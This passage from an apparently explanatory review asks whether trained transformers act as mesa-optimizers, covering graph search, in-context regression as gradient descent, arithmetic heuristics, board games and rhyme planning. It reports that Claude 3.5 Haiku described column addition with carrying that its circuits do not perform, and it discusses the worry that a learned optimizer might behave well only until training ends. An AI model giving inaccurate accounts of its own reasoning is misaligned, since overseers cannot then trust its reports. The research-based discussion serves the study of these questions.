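In a k-layer network, the first layer records the two ends of every arrow and copies the goal. The second gives each vertex the set of vertices within one step of it. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance these sets cover, much as in the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues recovered. The last layer checks which unvisited neighbors have the goal in their sets. The sets reach 2^(k−3) steps beyond a neighbor, and the step to that neighbor adds one, so the horizon is L = 1 + 2^(k−3). This is 9 for six layers and 129 for ten. In the example, the goal is four steps from A, so four layers are too few (L = 3) but five are enough (L = 5).

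This theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only a two-layer network, which performs depth-first search without looking beyond the current vertex's neighbors. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, then trained the rest on written searches through relabeled copies of one specially designed graph. Under an idealized form of gradient descent, the probability of a wrong move approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. This extends a result by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that a one-layer transformer can learn path-finding in trees from written steps. No one has yet proved that training can produce the layers that double the range, but Saparov and colleagues'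 experiments suggest that it can find something similar, at least on small graphs.

The look-ahead construction also relies on conditions that ordinary language models don't meet:

- Every position can attend to the whole input. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier text.
- After the first layer, attention is linear, without the softmax that language models use to turn attention scores into proportions.
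- Each vertex has its own coordinate in the network's vectors, so the network must be wider for larger graphs. A language model's width is fixed, and its input rarely comes as a neat list of edges.
- The sets are stored as counts, which can become enormous as the layers multiply them. By the paper's worst-case bound, a ten-layer network on a graph with 1,000 vertices could need numbers about 2,700 bits long. Language models usually compute with 16 bits or fewer.

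We therefore can't use a horizon of 129 to estimate what ten layers of a language model can do. Qwen3-32B has far more than ten layers, but Xu and colleagues could train it to only five steps.

### Do growing sets count as search?

The 2019 definition doesn't require a network to try routes one after another, so a network that grows all its sets in parallel can still meet it. In the example, the candidates are B and F and the routes that lead on from them. The network scores each neighbor by whether its set contains the goal, and selects one whose set does. Saparov and colleagues traced the relevant operations from the input to the answer, which is good but indirect evidence that their network makes this selection. A more direct test would be to add E to F's set and see whether the network switches to F.

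Path-merging seems to count as search on the 2019 definition, though a simple and exhaustive kind. One could object that the network is only mapping the graph, since the sets can grow the same way whatever the goal is, and the goal might matter only when the network reads off the answer. But breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also expands in every direction until it reaches the goal.

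The score is crude, at least in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. If the example had an extra arrow from F to E, the quickest route would go through F and take two moves. In a five-layer network, both B and F would pass the test, and the network would choose B because B comes first in the fixed order, so it would take four moves.

Two things together serve as the objective. The first is the goal vertex, which the network represents explicitly. In Brinkmann and colleagues' network, a probe could read it perfectly from the last position after the first layer. Changing the goal in the prompt redirects the same mechanism, so these networks come closer than the Sokoban player to the retargetable search that NicholasKees and janus described. But this goal comes from the user, not from training. The second is a test, built into the weights, of whether a neighbor leads to the goal. Nothing suggests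 that a prompt could make the network avoid E or look for the longest route instead.

The goal and the test together fit the definition of a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a learned optimizer might take extreme actions to keep increasing its objective. A yes-or-no test creates no incentive to do this, because nothing is left to increase once a neighboring node passes.

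## Small transformers that fit a regression in context

The networks in the path-finding studies choose between a handful of vertices. Researchers have applied the word "mesa-optimizer" most directly to transformers whose candidates are instead the possible settings of a small formula, which the network adjusts until the formula fits the examples in its prompt.

A language model that reads "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:" will usually continue with "pain", although its weights don't change. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples during the forward pass. It said that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers".

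### One gradient step by hand

Suppose the prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output that goes with 3. The hidden rule is to double the input, so the answer is 6. A simple inner model predicts wx for input x, where w is a single number that has to be learned from the prompt. The squared error on the examples and its slope are

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

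At w = 0 the slope is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1. The error falls from 10 to 2.5, and the prediction for input 3 becomes 3.

An attention layer can get the same number without ever writing down w. Attention compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each other position, and uses the matches to weight the "values" it adds up. Linear attention, which the graph-search theorem also used, applies the matches directly, without a softmax. If the query is the new input, the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs, and the layer scales its result by 0.1, it computes

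$$0.1 \times (2\times1\times3 + 4\times2\times3) = 3.$$

The two calculations agree because they are the same sum with the brackets moved. Gradient descent adds up the products yᵢxᵢ and then multiplies the total by the new input, while attention multiplies by the new input before adding.

Further layers can take further steps. The first layer also subtracts from each example output the part that the new w explains, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The next layer repeats the calculation on these remainders:

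| Layers | Implied w | Outputs left to explain | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 5.25 |

### What the trained layers computed

That construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression problems. Each problem had its own hidden linear rule and ten examples, and each input was a list of ten numbers. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand to take one gradient step at the learning rate that worked best on average.

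On 10,000 new problems, the trained and hand-set layers had the same error, and their predictions responded in almost the same way to changes in the test input. Different algorithms can give similar answers, so the researchers also averaged the two layers' weights, after correcting for scale. The resulting layer performed as well as either original. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a damped step, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent.

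The trained layer also got worse on large inputs, just as the hand-set one did. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate overshoots when inputs are larger than expected. If the examples above were (2, 4) and (4, 8), a rate of 0.1 would move w from 0 to 4, well past the correct value of 2. A layer that solved each problem exactly would not get worse on large inputs.

The match is looser for networks more like those used in practice. Linear networks with two or five layers did better than plain gradient descent. Their behavior could be reproduced with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the error. For the five-layer network, this required tuning ten extra numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved performance. With softmax attention, the agreement was good but worse than with linear attention.

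One critic found the single-layer result convincing but the rest only suggestive, since a flexible enough variant of gradient descent can be tuned to fit many networks. The critic also thought the single-layer result was almost guaranteed, because a linear layer can do so little. This has some support. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best such layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step differently in different directions. Any training that works well should therefore end up close to it. But the layer isn't trivial, because it multiplies the examples together, which changes the rule it applies to the new input with every prompt.

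Two methods can also make similar predictions on ordinary problems but differ in other ways. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. In that study, attacks that worked on one regression transformer often failed on classical algorithms, and even on the same kind of transformer trained from a different random start.

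### Predicting sequences, and the mesa-layer

The 2022 experiments trained networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas language models learn only to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each item is a list of numbers, and the next item is that list multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so the network has to estimate it from the items so far.

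The proposed algorithm has three stages:

1. The first layer copies each item to the position of the item after it. This turns the sequence into a set of examples, with each item as an input and its successor as the output.
2. The following layers rescale the inputs so that a gradient step will land closer to the best fit. In the two-example problem, the squares of the inputs add up to 5. Dividing the step by 5 instead of multiplying it by 0.1 gives w = 10/5 = 2, which is exactly right.
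3. A gradient step on the rescaled data gives the estimate, and the network applies it to the latest item.

The evidence for the copying stage is strong. Using probes, the researchers could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, and that layer attended to the current and previous positions. For the later stages, they found that the rescaled inputs and the next item were easier to read in deeper layers and longer sequences. A seven-layer softmax transformer also improved over a sequence almost exactly as seven steps of the proposed algorithm did, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy and not to resemble the transformer. The evidence for these later stages is weaker than the evidence for one linear layer, because other ways of approaching the best fit would probably produce similar results.

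The team also designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the whole fitting problem at once. For keys k and values v it computes

$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_i \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2,$$

and applies the resulting matrix to the query. The last term keeps the estimate from growing too large. In the two-example problem the solution is 10/(5 + 1/λ), which is close to 2 when λ is large. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than the seven-layer transformer. This fits the theory that ordinary layers approach the same solution gradually. But the mesa-layer is an optimizer because its designers made it one, so it is not itself an example of learned optimization.

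The transformers trained on sequences could also solve regression problems from examples without being trained on such problems. Given the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, however, they learn not only from the intended pairs 1→2 and 2→4 but also from the accidental pair 2→2, because their first layer joins every item to the next. With more examples, their predictions got slightly worse before improving, as happens in some language models. Placing a fine-tuned separator between examples reduced the problem. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the models had learned the objective of fitting every neighboring pair, which was right for the training sequences but slightly wrong for these regression problems.

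### When training finds a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training is certain to find this algorithm. They studied one linear attention layer that predicts sequences in which a hidden rule multiplies each coordinate by a number with absolute value 1. They proved that, from a suitable starting point, the layer learns to implement exactly one step of gradient descent if the first item of the sequence meets certain statistical conditions, which hold when its coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments.

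Even then, the learned optimizer may be a poor one. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence. The reason is that the layer has one step size for all sequences. To recover the rule for a coordinate of size x, it would need a step of 1/x². Training instead settles on the ratio of the average fourth power to the average sixth power, which for a normal distribution with variance σ² is

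$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

The prediction is then x²/(5σ²) times the true value, a factor that averages one fifth because x² averages σ². Large coordinates dominate the training error, so training produces a step small enough for them.

The result does not hold in general without the conditions on the first item. Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts with a list of ones, training does not produce plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggested that it produces a preconditioned version instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, similarly concludes from the wider literature that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a transformer runs in context.

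### Do large language models learn this way?

The critic of the 2022 paper argued that the regression experiments don't explain how GPT picks up tasks from examples. A regression prompt contains everything needed to work out the rule, but a model that continues a list of translations already learned the French for "bread" in training, and the examples mainly indicate which task to perform. It isn't obvious how to express that as gradient descent on a small formula. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", but they also conjectured that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms.

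In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the much bolder claim that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They reported that these examples change a model's attention outputs in a similar direction to real fine-tuning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and added the same network before training as a control. The untrained network can't learn in context, but on this measure it scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. They also pointed out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from later layers, which a forward pass has not yet computed. A version of gradient descent that doesn't use this information was more similar to in-context learning, but the average similarity rose only from 0.10 to 0.17, where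 1 is a perfect match.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's in-context answers depended heavily on the order of examples in the prompt. Order mattered less in fine-tuning, even with variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to it. The two methods also favored different tokens. These results count against the idea that the whole model fine-tunes itself. They are weaker evidence against the idea that some small inner model learns by gradient descent, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where it might be, and they left the question open.

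Later work points to a different mechanism for ordinary tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 language models. Especially in the larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose activations encode which task the examples illustrate. This finding fits the critic's view that the examples identify a task the model can already do.

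Some researchers still describe in-context learning in terms of weight updates, but more abstractly. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt affects a transformer block exactly as a small change to the block's weights would, and that the changes produced by successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent. But they acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is a matter of algebra. For any change to the weights, one can define a loss that slopes in the direction of that change and call the change a gradient step on that loss. The result also holds for untrained networks, so it can't show that a model has learned to optimize anything.

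Some recent language models have an update of this kind built in. DeltaNet layers, a type of linear attention, take one gradient step per token. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, let models take real gradient steps on a document as they read it. This reduced prediction error by 5–8% in softmax models, but by less than 1% in models with many Gated DeltaNet layers. Saka proposes that those layers already adapt to the document. If so, softmax models do at most part of this adapting on their own.

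### What the word covers here

Read literally, the 2019 definition makes a network that takes several gradient steps on its prompt a mesa-optimizer. The candidates are values of the inner weight, squared error is the score, and each step selects a better value. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent an optimizer when engineers run it, so it would be odd not to call it one when a network runs it. The definition fits the single-layer case less well, because the layer moves from 0 to 1 without evaluating either value.

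The main dispute is over whether these networks have an explicit objective. Skeptics distinguish a program that can follow the slope of any function from one that computes a fixed formula that happens to be the slope of squared error. The regression transformers are the second kind. If the goal were to minimize absolute error instead, the first step in the example would move w to 0.3 rather than 1, and nothing in the prompt could make the layer do that. Skeptics add that if computing a fixed formula counts as optimizing, almost any program optimizes something. Others reply that there may be no clear line between redirecting an optimizer and replacing it, since editing a few of the network's weights could retarget it.

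This literature uses "mesa-optimizer" narrowly, to mean a network that has learned to fit a model to its input. The network's objective is how well a formula matches the data in the prompt, not what its answer causes in the world. Lowering squared error creates no incentive for the network to influence which examples it sees next, or to behave well only until training ends. The results weaken one argument against the 2019 hypothesis, that gradient descent could never find an optimization algorithm, although linear attention makes this particular algorithm unusually easy to find.

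## Arithmetic and board games solved by many heuristics

The regression transformers learned one short algorithm, but they were trained on only one kind of problem. Large language models encounter arithmetic scattered through enormous amounts of text, with no instruction about which method to use. Researchers who looked inside these models found many heuristics rather than a single tidy method like the column addition children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length.

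### How language models add small numbers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was a single token, so a model produced the whole answer in one forward pass.

The team used activation patching on one attention head or multilayer perceptron at a time to find the parts of the model that do arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When the team replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

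They then examined single neurons, the units that make up a perceptron. Each neuron becomes active for certain inputs and can raise the scores of certain tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Of these, 91% matched at least one simple rule:

- Range: an input or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an input or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example because it is even.
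- Pattern: the digits fit a template, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: the two inputs are equal, which in subtraction points to 0.
- Multi-result: the neuron favors a few unrelated answers. This type occurs only in division.

Take 97 + 157 = 254. One neuron in Llama3-8B fits both the range 240 to 270 and the template with a 5 in the tens place, and it favors 254 and its neighbors. Another responds when both inputs leave a remainder of 2 on division by 5, as 97 and 157 do. Their sum must then leave a remainder of 4. Both inputs are also odd, so the sum must be even. Suppose that each rule adds one point to every answer it fits:

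| Rule | 244 | 254 | 255 | 259 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 240 and 270 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder 4 on division by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer gets the most points, although no single rule identifies it. In the real network, many more neurons take part, and they contribute unequally. Scoring the possible answers does not by itself amount to search, since an image classifier does the same.

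To test whether the model depends on these rules, the team switched off all neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. If several rules support each answer, removing one should cause only a partial drop. In a second test, the team used only the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons would matter for it. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons.

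The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest saved version with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons emerged gradually. In earlier versions, neurons from that set already accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an earlier algorithm that the heuristics later replaced.

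This is strong causal evidence, but the researchers chose the categories themselves, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a rule to count as an example of it. Column addition also works on separate digits, whereas these models receive "254" as one token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads single digits might add differently.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

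Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations into features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela's, and traced how the features influence one another. For 36 + 59, there are two main paths:

1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that entry in the one-digit addition table, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

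The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached its answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it searches.

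The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside explicit sums. For example, it is active when Haiku predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, because the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule covers only one pair of digits, but many calculations use it.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found the same kind of sharing in three Llama 3 models. They wrote each problem as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, and found a small set of neurons that matters in all three. When a model solved a problem as code or in words but failed it in symbols, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying random neurons'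 activations corrected almost none. Some of this effect may come from copying an answer that the model had already worked out, since the neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, but the experiment does show that the three formats share machinery.

### Modular addition, where training finds an algorithm

Transformers can also learn a compact method. In modular addition, sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour dial 9 + 5 = 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, recount how Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained on this task and proposed that they use a method now called the Clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On the 12-hour dial, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network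 can combine angles through identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

One procedure then works for every pair of numbers. Later researchers found a different algorithm, called Pizza, in some transformers trained on the same task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models use the Clock algorithm for ordinary addition too. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on numbers up to 99. The models represent each number on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. Haiku gets the same last digit from its addition table.

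Patching experiments showed that the helix preserves most of the information GPT-J uses to add. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and the evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods.

The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with a period of 10 will appear to follow a rule about last digits, and one that reads the straight line will appear to follow a rule about ranges. It is still unclear whether the model computes the sum with one operation or with many partial rules.

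Training favored a compact solution in the small networks because they had only one task to learn, and because a rough estimate of a sum's size is much less useful when the sum wraps around. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) draws a similar contrast for carrying. A small transformer trained on multiplication, with a suitable input format, learned to represent the carry explicitly. The paper attributes the lack of such a mechanism in large language models to training data that never required systematic carrying.

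Language models do hold some information about carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read carries from Olmo-3-7B's activations. But when Dalton patched activations between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, the model never gave the answer that matched the new carry. A more flexible method worked at best 12.5% of the time. Dalton notes that the model may not use the carries this way to calculate its answer, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

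Even if language models always added using the Clock algorithm or column addition, that would not make them optimizers in the 2019 sense, because both methods compute the answer directly, without comparing alternatives. Modular addition shows that training can find a general procedure, but such a procedure need not be search.

### Local rules in Othello

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from sequences of random legal moves. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and editing this representation changes the moves it predicts. The obvious way to compute the state of the board is to replay the game, turning over the trapped discs after each move.

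The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes many local rules instead. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom, so it makes mistakes that later layers have to correct.

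Other neurons recognize arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

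A reader pointed out that the obvious algorithm, replaying the game move by move, may not fit a transformer. Each board has to be computed from the finished board before it, but a transformer processes all the moves through the same layers in parallel. The previous board is finished by the same layer as the current one, and the network can't go back to an earlier layer to use it. Another reader thought OthelloGPT might already be close to the best its architecture allows. In that case, its many rules would reflect the limits of a forward pass rather than a failure of training to find something simpler.

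### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Unlike adding numbers or listing legal moves, choosing a good move in tic-tac-toe requires thinking about consequences, at least for a player who hasn't memorized the game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The reward depended on whether the answer had the right format, whether the move was legal, and whether a complete search of the game showed it to be optimal.

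The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, raised its share of optimal moves from 8.0% to 75.6%. It did almost as well on positions outside its training set as on those in it, so it had not just memorized the answers.

To see what had changed internally, Nagar and Tan trained probes on the model's activations before and after the reinforcement learning. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

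| Information in the activations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The stage of the game became more prominent in the middle layers, but strategic information did not become easier to read. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model improved by making better use of information already in the prompt, not by learning to reason about strategy.

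They also patched activations between 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. When they replaced the activations at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same change at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows where in the model the choice becomes decisive, but not how the model arrives at it.

The probe results are weak evidence against search. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so, as they acknowledge, they would miss anything that happens only while it writes. They also tested a fixed list of concepts, and a model that searches might represent positions using concepts that weren't on the list.

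The model's play is more informative. When at most two legal moves remain, a player can find the best move by checking at most two short lines of play. In these positions the model chose an optimal move 83.1% of the time, while picking legal moves at random would have done so 76.0% of the time. Any reliable search, whether in the activations or in the written reasoning, should have come close to 100%.

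Nagar and Tan also compared the model's choices on boards with its choices on rotated or mirrored versions of them. A reliable search would find matching moves on both. Where each board had a single best move, the model's choices matched in only about 60% of cases. This is weaker evidence against search than it seems, because the model found the best move in only 62% of such positions. If its successes on the two boards were independent, it would be right on both 39% of the time. The model may treat matching boards somewhat alike, or some positions may be easy in any orientation.

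The written reasoning does contain attempts at look-ahead. In one example, O is to move on this board:

```
O  O  X
X  X  .
.  O  X
```

The model proposed that O take the empty square on the right, predicted that X would have to reply in the center, and concluded that O could force a win. In fact, X already occupied the center and could win on either empty square. Nagar and Tan note that the move was optimal although the model misdescribed the board. But O would have lost equally quickly with either move, so either would have counted as optimal, and the example provides no evidence that the written plan helped.

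### Would search have helped?

Training on these tasks did little to favor search. An adder can compute the right sum directly, so comparing candidate sums would waste computation. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, so no legal move was better than another. Tic-tac-toe rewards look-ahead, but it has only 5,478 reachable positions, and many of them share simple patterns, unlike the instances in the 2019 toy model.

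The results are therefore more direct evidence against the 2019 argument from compression. In arithmetic, large models seem to have learned overlapping rules instead of a compact procedure, much as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted. A large network may have so much capacity that training puts little pressure on it to replace working rules with a shorter procedure.

Heuristics don't rule out search either, since a search could use them to propose and score candidates, as AlphaGo's does. A model can also use different methods for different tasks. The Anthropic researchers who traced Haiku's addition also found that it chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. For small sums, though, heuristic neurons account for so much of the models' accuracy that a hidden search could contribute little.

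Heuristics are not just a symptom of weak arithmetic. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, Llama3-70B got 97% of additions right and showed the same mechanism as GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which got only 23% and 30% right. Switching off its heuristics had an even larger effect than in those two models. It is less clear how far the findings apply to current models.

The evidence for games comes from much smaller networks. Nagar and Tan entered their trained model in a tournament that included frontier models. It drew all 16 games against one of the lighter frontier models, but lost 84 of its 154 games overall, all to stronger frontier models. The tournament recorded only moves, so it doesn't show whether the stronger models won through better heuristics, internal search or look-ahead in their written reasoning.

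## Language models that choose a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets give a language model something to prepare for, unlike addition problems, where the answer is the next thing it writes. The end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first, several words earlier. Suppose the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" at the start and write a line that leads there. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell them apart. Couplets suit this purpose because researchers know roughly where the rhyming word will come and how it has to sound.

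### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on, and not just as the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write text that prepares for the word or concept.

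Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin has not shaped the words leading up to it.

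A successful probe doesn't show that either condition holds. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting requires no plan.

Some researchers accept a weaker standard. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning if its activations reveal what it will write. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break and tried to recover the next paragraph from them. A trained linear map scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. They also copied the activations into the same model running on a blank prompt and let it write, which scored 0.43. Text from the blank prompt alone scored 0.20, and text from a model that had seen the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The linear map recovered much less about the outline of a whole document.

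The activations contain information about the coming paragraph, but much of it may be the general topic, which the earlier text largely determines. The copying method gives stronger evidence than a probe, because the copied activations cause the new text. The original model still might not depend on them, since it can also use all the earlier text.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the carrot line to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation. Using the same feature-tracing method as in their work on addition, they found this sequence instead:

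1. At the end of the first line, "it" activates features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, these activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model has not yet written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features help produce "rabbit" itself.

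To test this, the researchers changed the features at the line break and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also lacked the original's comparison, so the plan had affected the middle of the line as well as its end. The same kind of change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

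The team also injected words the model had not chosen. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense and leads naturally to its last word but doesn't rhyme. The injected word evidently controlled the line, and in the successful cases no later computation overrode it for failing to rhyme.

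Haiku therefore meets both conditions in these examples, but it is less clear how often it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The method replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation and takes the attention patterns as given. It produced satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from those successes, and they describe them as existence proofs.

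A later Anthropic team tested the same couplet on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break, the description included both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at about equal rates.

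The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. It also changed the topic from carrots to cheese, so part of the effect may not have come from the planned word. The descriptions sometimes include false details about the text, so the steering result is better evidence than the descriptions.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Anthropic's models are closed, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on them. Most of the follow-up work uses open models, and some of it starts with a much shorter plan. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it.

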